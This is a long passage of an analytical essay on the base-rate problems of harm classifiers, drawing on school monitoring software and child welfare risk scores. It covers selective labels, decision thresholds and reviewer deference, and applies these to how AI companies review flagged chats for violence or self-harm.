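Under the same assumptions, the invented chat classifier has an AUC of about 0.999. Most developers would be pleased with that, but more than 99.9% of its flags are wrong. For very rare harms, a company needs to know how the classifier performs on ordinary traffic at the threshold the company uses.

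### What school monitoring shows

School monitoring software is a closer match to chat scanning than a hotline is, because nobody has to complain first. Thousands of US school districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices.

Companies keep their false alarm rates private, but some school districts have their own records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues. Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms.

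A precision of a little over one third is far higher than 0.09%, but the two figures measure different things. Gaggle looks for signs that students might hurt themselves or others, and also flagged photos for suspected nudity. An incident could need a counselor's attention without being a credible plan of violence. If the officials had counted only planned attacks as real, precision would surely have been much lower. The records also cannot show what Gaggle missed.

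Even so, the alerts were a burden. After the software was introduced, Lawrence's superintendent said that too little training had left staff unprepared and overwhelmed, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. This example comes from a single school district with roughly four alerts a day.

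In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle's monitoring produced alerts about nearly 2,200 students between October 2023 and October 2024, or about 10% of enrollment. At the district's arts school, it produced alerts about roughly one in four students, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Young artists and writers may well set off more false alarms than other students, but the alert counts alone cannot prove it.

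Some staff see value even in a false alarm. A counselor in the Vancouver district said an alert gave her a chance to meet a student she might not otherwise have met. That is a fair point about a talk with a counselor, but it would not apply to a police visit.

### How common are signs of suicidal planning?

OpenAI has published estimates for some kinds of risk, but not for planned violence. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, it estimated 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages.

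ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. If the rate has stayed the same, 0.15% of 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million people.

At this base rate, precision is a smaller problem. If a system judged each user once a week with the invented classifier's error rates, 57% of its flags would be real. But there would be far too many real cases to review. Spending 12.15 minutes on each of the 1.2 million people would take 243,000 hours a week, even if the software never raised a false alarm. Reviewers would need to pick out the much smaller group of people in immediate danger, and that group's low base rate would make precision a problem again.

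The estimates are uncertain for a related reason. Suppose 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and a classifier with the same error rates checks them all. It would flag 0.045% of messages correctly and 0.1% by mistake, so counting the flags would give nearly three times the true figure. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the false positive rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the difference between the sensitivity and the false positive rate, but only if they know both error rates precisely. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its numbers significantly.

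### When is a flag worth acting on?

A company's flags can be worth reviewing even when their precision is low. If nine flags in ten are false but the tenth prevents a murder, most people would want someone to review all ten. A decision rule can make the trade-off between false flags and prevented harm explicit.

Let p be the probability that a case is real, given everything the reviewer knows. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a harmless case, and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a real one. Treat correct decisions as costing nothing. If the reviewer escalates, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the reviewer dismisses the case, it is p × C_FN. Escalating is better when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

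p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should escalate whenever p is above 1%. In general, if a miss is N times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when there are fewer than N false alarms for each real case. In the invented example, the classifier leaves about 1,100 false alarms for each real plan, and human review reduces that to about 14.

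The harm from a false positive (C_FP) depends on what the company does with a flagged chat. If a reviewer reads a harmless chat, the reviewer loses a few minutes and the user loses some privacy, so a low threshold makes sense. Banning an account should require a higher probability that the flag is correct, and sending the police should require a higher one still. A company that used one threshold for all three would either review too few chats or call the police too often.

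A wrongful police response can do serious damage. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates who had teased her about her tanned complexion. Gaggle detected the joke, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

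A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school. This leaves little room to weigh how likely the threat is to be real. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

Police can also frighten or injure people before discovering a mistake. Brookings' *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* quotes Taki Allen, a student affected by a false alarm from an AI surveillance system, who recalled wondering, "was I about to die?"

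Sending authorities after a person at risk of suicide can itself cause harm. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, officers reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalization under a state law for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Some of those students may be alive because of it. But an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember being involuntarily examined as traumatic and damaging. A teenager who expects to be hospitalized may also stop writing honestly, which would make later warning signs harder to find.

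A child welfare investigation usually does less harm than an armed police response, but it is still a serious intrusion. NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes needless investigations and removals, argues that an investigation can be "enormously traumatic" for children even when they stay at home. But if the agency screens out a report, the family often never learns that anyone called.

Failing to investigate can also leave children at risk. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California, most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. But a screener needs to know how many reports involve maltreatment, and most uninvestigated reports may still involve none, because the calculation covers only children whose maltreatment was later confirmed.

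A missed mass shooting is so much worse than a wrongful police visit that the threshold for acting can be close to zero. If the miss counts as 10,000 times as bad, the rule is to act whenever p is above 0.01%. The invented classifier's flags average 0.09%, so a company with no other information would send the police to the homes behind all million flags every week.

Nobody would accept that, and the rule does not really require it. The rule treats each case separately and assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of harm, but police have limited time. A million pointless visits would keep officers away from real emergencies, and they would soon stop taking the company's warnings seriously. Each additional false alarm therefore does more harm than the last. Paying a reviewer to read the conversation first is also better than acting on the classifier alone.

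C_FN should also include only the harm that acting would prevent. If a police visit stops one planned attack in five, C_FN for not sending the police is a fifth of the harm of an attack. Grimon and Mills similarly distinguish a child's level of risk from the benefit of one more investigation. A family can have a very high score and gain little from another visit if social workers are already in the home every week.

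In a letter after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said it had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, which lets vaguer threats qualify. This is sensible if the company has learned that vague conversations are more dangerous than it thought, because p is then higher for those cases. But missing an attack was just as harmful before the shooting. If the company lowered its threshold only because a miss had drawn wide publicity, it would make more false police referrals without having learned anything about which users are dangerous. Those mistakes would get much less attention, since most people who get a needless police visit don't report it to the press.

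## What does the score learn to predict?

A model can learn to predict only what someone has recorded, and no agency has a complete record of which children come to harm. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says its developers would ideally have used reports that nobody acted on, with two years of follow-up to see which children were hurt. Such data do not exist, because agencies investigate some of the families, and their actions affect what happens to the children.

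The developers therefore needed a proxy outcome. Deaths and near-fatal injuries are objective but too rare to model. Over nearly five years, the county counted only 21 children who died or had a near-fatal injury more than 50 days after a report. Confirmed findings of maltreatment are not very meaningful for discretionary reports, which are the large majority. Removal to foster care is serious, recorded and common enough to model. Within two years, 13% of children whose reports the county had screened in were removed, compared with 5% of children whose reports it had screened out.

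Grimon and Mills give a similar reason for the choice in Larimer County. Staff have some discretion over removals, but a removal is still one of the more reliable signs of severe concern in an agency's files.

### Why Allegheny County dropped one of its targets

The first version of the AFST had two models. One predicted removal if the county screened the report in, and the other predicted a new report about the child if the county screened it out. The screener saw whichever score was higher. For version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues kept only the removal model.

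The team saw several problems with predicting new reports. A child caught in a custody dispute can be reported repeatedly without being in danger. Racial disproportion is greatest at the reporting stage, so a model that predicts reports tends to overrepresent Black children. Screeners were less convinced that cases with high scores for a new report needed investigating than cases with high removal scores. The new-report scores also added nothing to the removal scores when the team compared both with hospital injuries.

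Before the change, the county could say that the predicted outcome was independent of the child welfare system, because new reports come from the community. Removal is a better sign of serious harm, but the agency has much more influence over it.

### The objection that removal is the agency's own decision

If caseworkers are quicker to remove children from some kinds of families than from others, a model trained on removals will learn that habit along with any real differences in danger. In *Researching AI Applications in Child Welfare*, Redden and Guha write, "Risk models often learn the intervention system, not latent harm." Vaithianathan and colleagues accept this concern as valid.

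A model that predicts removals can also miss children who need a different kind of help. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agency can often make a child safer without separating the family. If screeners prioritized only children likely to be removed, the children who need other help could be worse off, and families might come to see the agency as an adversary.

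The county replies that a judge decides on removals and that parents, children and the county all have lawyers, which does guard against needless removals. But a judge rules only on cases that reach court, so can do nothing about families nobody investigated.

### Hospital records as an outside check

Hospital records are better evidence, because the child welfare agency does not write them. For version 1, a trusted third party matched the county's reports with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. The department published these rates of hospital visits:

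| Reason for visit | Children scoring 1 | Children scoring 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-inflicted injury (ages 7–17) | 0.03% | 0.65% | About 21 |
| Physical assault | 0.18% | 3.14% | About 17 |
| Accidental fall | 3.79% | 5.25% | 1.4 |

The pattern is encouraging because the score is much more closely related to assault and self-harm than to falls, which happen in every family. However, the team used the highest score each child had ever received and counted hospital visits from before the report as well as after it, so some of the injuries may have prompted the report.

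For version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues also looked at hospital visits after a report. The odds of a visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high for children in the high-risk group as for other children. The team used cancer as a placebo test because abuse does not cause it. A link between cancer and high scores would suggest that the model was picking out children who use hospitals more. The odds ratio for cancer was 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.61, which is compatible with no link.

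The team's conclusion that the AFST was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only" goes too far. Among children who were not Black, the odds ratio was 1.68 for cancer (1.16 to 2.43) and 1.60 for abusive injury. The cancer estimate is imprecise, but the placebo test did not clearly succeed for this group. The test also can't rule out poverty as an explanation, because unsafe housing can injure children whose parents treat them well.

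Injuries are a noisy measure of maltreatment. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 hospital admissions of children under five in England for fractures or head and neck injuries. Hospitals had coded only 3.2% as related to maltreatment. Those codes depend on staff suspecting abuse, and only 28.6% of the departments surveyed in *Recognition of child maltreatment in emergency departments in Europe* reported using a screening tool for it.

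Hospital records also miss much of the harm. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, 70% of the children had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment. (Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans on low incomes.)

The hospital results are good evidence that the AFST reflects more than the agency's habits, because high-scoring children are injured more often. They are much weaker evidence that it ranks neglect cases correctly, and many of the cases where screeners have discretion involve neglect. Hospital records are still useful, and Grimon and Mills used them to build an outcome measure for the Larimer trial.

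### The families nobody visited

Even with a perfect outcome measure, an agency would still have the problem of selective labels, because it learns what was happening in a home only if it investigates. Suppose an agency gets 1,000 reports, half about parents' drug use and half about truancy. Its screeners believe truancy is never serious, so they screen out every truancy report.

| | Drug use | Truancy |
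|---|---|---|
| Reports | 500 | 500 |
| Children really harmed | 50 | 50 |
| Families visited | 500 | 0 |
| Harmed children found | 50 | 0 |

If an analyst counts the unvisited families as safe, the model will learn to give truancy reports a risk of zero. Leaving those families out means the training data contains no truancy reports, so the model must extrapolate from the drug cases to score them. Suppose it gives truancy reports low scores too.

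When the agency tests either model against its records, the model flags all 50 children known to be harmed, so its measured sensitivity is 100% even though its true sensitivity is 50%. Once the agency starts using the model, the low scores confirm what screeners already believed. They still visit no truancy families, so next year's data have the same gap and a model retrained on them repeats the mistake.

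*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes this loop. The decision-maker publishes a model, scores each new case, and sees the outcome only if the score is above a threshold. Using the model can also change the outcomes. In child welfare, this happens when help makes a dangerous home safer, and the family then looks in later data as if it had been low-risk all along.

Vaithianathan and colleagues trained version 2 of the AFST only on children whose reports the county had screened in, which left 45,801 of 82,211 records. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) recommends the same approach for predicting whether children who return home from foster care will have to leave again, using only the children who did return. This avoids counting unvisited families as safe, but it changes what the model predicts. Let Y = 1 mean that a removal follows, X be what the records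 contain, and D = 1 mean that staff investigated. The model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of removal among families like those staff chose to investigate, while the screener needs an estimate for every reported family.

Allegheny County's blind spot is smaller than the one in the example. About 53% of the children it screened out were reported again within two years, so the county often got another chance to decide whether to investigate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) also found few reports there that screeners were almost certain to screen out. A model trained on investigated families gave those reports fairly low scores, in line with the screeners' decisions. This agreement is reassuring unless the screeners and the model are wrong about the same families.

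### Methods for filling the gap

A counterfactual risk model estimates what would happen to a child if the agency did not investigate. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, built one from more than 30,000 Allegheny calls. They trained it on screened-out reports to predict another report within six months. They could not use removal as the outcome, because the county removes children only after an investigation.

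To test the model on all families, they estimated the missing outcomes. Let m be the predicted chance of another report if the county screens this one out, and q the estimated chance that it screens out a report like this. Let y be 1 if another report followed and 0 if not. The estimate for each case is then:

- screened out: m + (y − m) / q
- investigated: m

If q is 25%, the prediction error on a screened-out report counts four times, because that report also represents three similar ones that the county investigated. The average over all cases is reliable if either m or q comes from a correct model, so statisticians call the method "doubly robust".

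By this measure, a conventional model trained on all calls underestimated the risk to families the county had investigated, because investigations and services had made another report less likely. If the county had used the conventional model to choose half of all calls for investigation, it would have screened out nearly half of the children it later removed from their homes, compared with 27% under the counterfactual model.

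These results assume that one family's investigation does not affect another family's outcome, that every report has some chance of being screened out, and that the records contain everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the child's risk. Coston and colleagues think the last assumption is plausible because their data included the screeners' ratings of danger, but nobody can test it, and screeners also hear the caller. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same difficulty in heart medicine, where doctors decide whom to test partly from information that the model does not have. Coston and colleagues also had to predict new reports, an outcome that Allegheny County had dropped as a poor sign of harm.

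De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova's method is meant for cases that staff never investigate. They train a second model to predict the screeners' decisions. If it gives a report less than a 5% chance of investigation, they label the child as safe, on the assumption that screeners are right when they agree. In the truancy example, this would make matters worse by labeling 50 harmed children as safe in the training data.

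De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) extend the idea to cases that screeners consistently investigate. They also check whether the agreement comes from many screeners or only one or two. In hotline data, their method improved precision for high-risk cases that screeners recognized but a removal model did not. They warn that records of decisions cannot show whether agreement reflects shared expertise or shared bias.

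Researchers can also use disagreement between screeners, an approach that *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) traces to earlier work on selective labels. If one screener investigates 60% of calls and another 40%, the first screener's extra investigations provide some evidence about the kinds of cases the second closes. This works only if both get similar calls, and staff on nights and weekends may get different ones. It also can't help with truancy reports if every screener closes them.

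Without such assumptions, the data may support only a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for cases where decision-makers know things that the records leave out. In the truancy example, anywhere from 0 to 500 of the unvisited children could have been harmed, so the model's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 9% to 100%. Someone would have to visit some of those children's families to narrow the range much.

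### What could an AI company train on?

An AI company can train a score to predict reviewers' verdicts, confirmed policy violations or bans. The company makes all of these decisions itself, without a judge or a home visit, so they are weaker evidence of harm than a child's removal from home. Violence itself is harder to use because it is rare and investigators may never connect an attack to a chat.

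Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 conversations, and 2,000 of them are written as fiction. Reviewers dismiss fiction on sight because they have found it nearly always harmless, but 20 of these stories are real plans. The company then trains a new classifier on the reviewers' verdicts, and it stops flagging fiction. Reviewers have a fifth less work and agree with more of the flags, so the new classifier looks better. But reviewers no longer see plans like those 20, so even a more careful reviewer couldn't catch them.

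The Tumbler Ridge attack shows how a wrong label could get into the data. Before the attack, OpenAI's staff had decided not to tell the police about the suspect. If someone had trained a model on police referral decisions at that point, the suspect's account would have been labeled as one not to refer. The company could correct that label because the attack made the news, but it may never hear about less publicized cases.

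Successful action distorts the data in the opposite direction. Police arrested the Florida man who had threatened his former girlfriend before he attacked her. If a company counted only completed attacks as harm when training a model, it would label his messages harmless, much as Coston and colleagues' conventional model scored families who had received help as low-risk. A counterfactual model would need examples of similar threats on which nobody acted, and a responsible company should have very few.

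Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would supply some missing verdicts, but not outcomes. For those, a company would need information from outside:

| Possible outcome | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Police findings after a police referral | Interviews, searches and messages to other people | Available only for users the company referred |
| Police requests for a user's data | Cases that came to light without the company's flag | Cover many kinds of crime |
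| Complaints from people who know the user | Facts missing from the chats | Can be mistaken or malicious |
| Convictions and protective orders | A court's judgment | Slow, and affected by whom police pursue |
| Hospital and death records, for self-harm | Serious harm recorded by someone else | Very sensitive, and hard to match to accounts |

Police requests would be the easiest place to start because companies already have them. For requests about violence, OpenAI could check whether its classifier had flagged the accounts beforehand and what reviewers had decided. The sample would be small and would leave out attackers whose chats the police never requested, but it could include users whom the classifier or the reviewers had missed.

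To use court or hospital records, a company would have to match accounts to real people. In Allegheny County, the third party used names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. A chatbot company may have only an email address, and many users would object to having their chats linked to their medical records. If a company did match accounts to court records, it should copy the placebo test too. If flagged users had more convictions for violence but just as many extra convictions for shoplifting, the classifier might be flagging people whom the police arrest often rather than people who are planning an attack.

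## Do reviewers defer to the score?

People who review a machine's output can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output without enough checking. If screeners approve whatever the software recommends, the agency pays for human review that provides no protection. If they ignore the software, the agency has bought a model that changes nothing. Psychologists call a reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion".

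Laboratory research supports both fears. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) cites one study in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and another in which they tended to move their predictions toward a machine's advice. The paper cautions that crowdworkers, who are often paid to take part in such experiments online, lack the context and experience of actual decision-makers.

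Child welfare staff generally notice risk scores, especially very high ones, but they rarely change a judgment they have already made to match the score.

### How to measure deference

To measure a score's influence on reviewers, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it, preferably by assigning access at random. The rate at which reviewers agree with the score can mislead, because the score and the reviewers' judgment may reflect the same facts. Suppose a team investigates 70 of 100 high-scoring reports when it cannot see the scores, and 75 when it can. The team that sees the scores agrees with them 75% of the time, but seeing them added only five investigations.

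For a single judgment, researchers who study advice often calculate the "weight of advice":

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

If a screener first puts the risk at 10%, sees a model's estimate of 50% and settles on 20%, the screener has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the model's estimate, so the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the screener ignored the model's estimate, and 1 means the screener adopted it. The calculation only works if the screener made an estimate before seeing the model's.

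### Inside the Douglas County meetings

Douglas County, Colorado, came close to meeting that condition. It randomly assigned its teams to see the score or not, and those with access were supposed to make a first assessment before opening it. Eiermann and colleagues obtained video of 52 meetings, 41 of which were clear enough to transcribe. Those 41 meetings covered 207 reports, and the teams had a score for some of them.

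Before seeing a score, teams spent an average of about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on discussion. Most reports were ambiguous. Callers left out important details, and divorcing parents accused each other of things nobody could check.

When the score matched the team's view, staff welcomed it and moved on. One worker said a score "sounds about right". Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. Even when the score changes no decisions, this agreement can make people more confident than they should be. The team had already read much of the family history that went into the score, so treating a match as confirmation partly counted the same evidence twice.

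Staff got little help from scores in the middle of the scale. One team could not decide about a complicated report, so they opened the score and found an 8, which did not help. Another worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

But an 8 was not neutral, because children scoring below 9 at the time had less than a 5% chance of removal from home within two years. The teams talked only about the score, although the predicted removal rate was beside it on the screen. They apparently treated each point as adding the same amount of risk. An agency could probably prevent some of this misreading by making the predicted rate the most prominent number on the screen.

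Teams discussed scores most when they disagreed with them, but usually to explain why the score was wrong. Staff said the tool gave too much weight to old history and to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or could not reflect the family's current situation. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. Teams closed four other reports because the family was already seeing a social worker or had a referral to a substance abuse counselor.

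Some of these explanations were sound. The tool did leave out the current allegation, and a family with a social worker may gain little from another investigation. Others were wrong. One worker thought a score was probably low because the family's only history was a drunk-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records, so the charge could not have affected the score.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open report about the child. After seeing a score of 20, a worker said somebody needed to talk to the family, and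 the team contacted the colleagues handling the open report.

If about half of the 207 reports had a score, in line with the trial's design, the two changes would be about 2% of the scored reports. Both were toward doing more.

The researchers also tested whether teams investigated reports with higher scores more often. They found no significant association, but the estimate is imprecise. The logistic regression coefficient was −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04. By those rounded figures, a report scoring ten points higher could have had from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation. The teams therefore did not simply follow the score, but it may have had a moderate influence on their decisions.

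Staff knew that researchers were recording them, and one said so on tape. This might have made them explain their disagreements more carefully or follow the instructions more closely. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that people censored themselves much, because they chatted freely about their personal lives. The recordings also come from one county, soon after it introduced the tool. Staff had completed a three-hour training course, but some admitted they had not read the training materials. Teams might come to trust a score more, or less, after years of seeing what happened to the families.

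Transcripts can also miss influence that nobody mentions. Teams sometimes guessed the score aloud before opening it. A worker who expected a high score might have argued for an investigation from the start, and in the transcript the score would appear only to confirm the decision.

### Decisions with and without a score

The trial that produced these recordings is a broader test. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aide* describes a design in which staff decided half of the reports with the score and half without it. Maria Fitzpatrick and Christopher Wildeman of Cornell University, who had not built the tool, led the evaluation and published the results with Katharine Sadowski in 2025.

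According to Eiermann and colleagues, staff who could see scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to close low-risk ones. They suggest that workers worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily. The trial's three authors also worked on the transcript study, so the two studies are not fully independent, but they used different methods and their results are consistent.

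The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which reviewed a 2023 draft of the trial, adds that staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources, and that the tool cut the time spent on each report by about 5%. At the average pace in the recorded meetings, that would be a little over half a minute.

The response to a score was larger in Northampton County, where supervisors used it to help decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Douglas County showed the same pattern, with high scores increasing action more than low scores reduced it.

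Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found the opposite pattern in a large county in the western United States. For technical reasons, the county's software could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some others to a less formal track, but had no effect on high-risk reports. The effects were small and faded over time, even as teams consulted the score more often. The researchers suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the tool or stopped caring what it showed.

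This study is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial. After the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 for both. That difference is in the opposite direction to the effect the researchers estimate, so the morning meetings probably differed in ways unrelated to the score. The researchers couldn't check whether the same gap existed before the tool because the timestamps were unreliable.

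### Experience and overrides in Allegheny County

Allegheny County gives the score more force than the Colorado counties do. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) found that after the county introduced the tool, screeners' decisions moved closer to its assessments. The paper also covers a glitch in the scores.

Cheng and Chouldechova asked whether this depended on experience. They studied 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019, leaving out those where staff had no choice about investigating. The screeners included 11 senior staff who had done the job before the AFST was introduced, 16 junior staff who started afterward, and 49 temporary staff who filled in. The researchers controlled for the type of allegation, the children's ages, the supervisor, the month and other factors.

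Each extra point on the score was associated with a 0.8 percentage point higher chance of an investigation for senior screeners and about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, this adds up to roughly 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior screeners. Senior screeners investigated more often at every score, but the estimated gap shrank from nearly 10 percentage points at a score of 1 to about 4 at a score of 20.

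This fits the idea that people who learned the job with the tool lean on it more. But temporary screeners followed the score about as weakly as senior ones did, so inexperience alone cannot explain the pattern. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that temporary staff may use the tool too rarely to rely on it. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners. And since screeners could read many of the records behind the score, even the 0.8 points may partly reflect decisions they would have made without the score.

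Overrides are a more direct sign that staff will disagree with the score. Under the rules at the time, a removal score of 18 or higher made a report a "mandatory" screen-in, which only a supervisor could override. The study included 1,494 such reports between December 2016 and July 2018. Of these, 63% led to an investigation, so supervisors overrode the other 37%.

Other counts are similar. An earlier study cited by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins. *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that Carnegie Mellon University researchers found social workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. The figures cover different periods and kinds of disagreement, but all are far too high for a workforce that approves everything automatically.

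Still, screeners may not override the tool every time they disagree with it. Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the county's screeners for a study published in 2022. According to the department's summary, some felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, and they felt that the county discounted their feedback. The department has an interest in defending its tool, which makes its account of these complaints more believable.

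The same screeners did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to see what would change. But they used details of the allegation to form a picture of what was happening in the family, then decided whether to rely on the score.

The county treats the high override rate as evidence of prudent use. That may be right, but the rate shows only that staff are willing to disagree with the score. They could be catching the model's mistakes or dismissing good warnings.

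### Why the results differ

The counties differ in how they present the score and what follows from a high one:

| County | When staff see the score | What a high score triggers | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | After a first assessment | No default | Slightly more investigations of high-risk reports |
| Allegheny | After recording the call, before recommending a decision | Default to investigate, which a supervisor can override | Decisions moved closer to the scores |
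| Western county | During the team's meeting | A warning color, but no default | Fewer investigations of low-risk reports, fading over time |
| Northampton | Alongside the case records | Supervisors keep their discretion | More placements and services for the highest-risk children |

It probably matters a great deal whether a team sees the score before or after it reaches a decision. Douglas County teams opened the score after they had agreed on a decision. The score couldn't influence that first judgment, but the judgment was also hard to change, because the team would have had to start the argument again. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the person leading the meeting could open the score while the team was meeting, so it could affect the discussion. Showing the score early makes it more likely to correct the team's mistakes, but also to mislead the team.

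A default makes it more work to disagree with the score. In Douglas County, a team could ignore a score of 19 by explaining to one another why it was too high. An Allegheny screener who wants to close a report with the same score has to persuade a supervisor to override the default. On a busy evening, a screener with mild doubts may let the default stand. Management can also create pressure without a formal rule. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score".

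Cheng and Chouldechova's results suggest that a default can also make staff treat a range of scores alike. Among mandatory reports, a higher score was no longer significantly associated with the decision once the researchers accounted for other facts about the case, so a 20 did not clearly affect the decision more than an 18.

Staff may treat even a color as a recommendation. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports that had nearly the same predicted risk but fell on either side of a color change on the screen. Investigations rose where the label changed from orange to red, although the county had never told staff what to do about a red score. Most of the other color changes had no detectable effect, and one had an effect in an unexpected direction, so the red result could partly be chance.

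Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring cases by default unless the team gives reasons for an override. They think group meetings reduce the danger of automation bias. The Douglas County transcripts support that view, since colleagues readily helped one another find reasons to doubt the score. But the default would also have pushed those teams to investigate families who already had a social worker.

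Teaching staff what the model uses would not necessarily make them follow the score more often, but it would give them better reasons when they override it. A worker who knows that the score leaves out the current allegation has a good reason to override a low score when a caller describes a fresh injury. A worker who wrongly believes that the score includes criminal records may discount a high score that came from other data.

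These explanations are plausible, but the studies cannot separate them. Douglas and Allegheny Counties differ in the order, the default, the override rule and the use of teams. The trials compared having a score with not having one, so they cannot show how much each design feature contributed.

### When the flag comes first

A child welfare screener can form an opinion before opening the score, but a person who reviews AI conversations usually sees one only because software flagged it. Even if the company hides the classifier's score, the reviewer knows the conversation was flagged as suspicious. The reviewer has no estimate from before the flag to compare with the final one, so nobody can calculate the weight of advice from ordinary cases.

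Chat reviewers who have only worked from flags resemble what Cheng and Chouldechova call junior screeners, because both learned the job with an algorithm already in place. Junior and senior screeners in Allegheny County differed only slightly, so this resemblance alone is no reason to expect reviewers to follow flags blindly. But if all of a company's reviewers had learned this way, it would have no senior group to compare them with.

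Flags could push reviewers toward seeing threats or toward dismissing them. Someone who reads a bitter joke after a warning about violence may see a threat that a reader without the warning would not. But someone who has dismissed hundreds of jokes and crime stories that week may dismiss the next flag out of habit. In the earlier invented example, only one flag in about 1,100 was a real plan of violence. Reviewers with a queue like that would get far more practice dismissing flags than confirming them.

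Reviewers may also dismiss flags because doing so takes less work. In Allegheny County, disagreeing with a high score takes extra effort, whereas at OpenAI, acting on a serious flag does, because staff then have to investigate the case more deeply. If dismissing a flag takes one click and escalating it takes an hour, a tired reviewer has a reason to dismiss it. The decision not to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge attack does not look like automation bias, though we can't tell from one case what reviewers usually do.

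Automatic penalties would reverse this. If software has already paused an account, leaving it paused is easier than lifting the pause. The same reviewer could therefore defer too much to automatic bans and too little to warnings that need a police referral.

Chat reviewers also lack the Douglas County teams' best reason for disagreeing with the score, which was that it ignored the new allegation. A chat classifier may have scored the same messages the reviewer reads. If a language model also writes a fluent explanation of why a conversation is dangerous, the reviewer may find that harder to reject than a number alone. Eiermann and colleagues leave open how staff would respond to newer AI tools that analyze written allegations, or to any tool used where decisions are faster and less formal. Chat review could involve both AI analysis of text and faster, less formal decisions.

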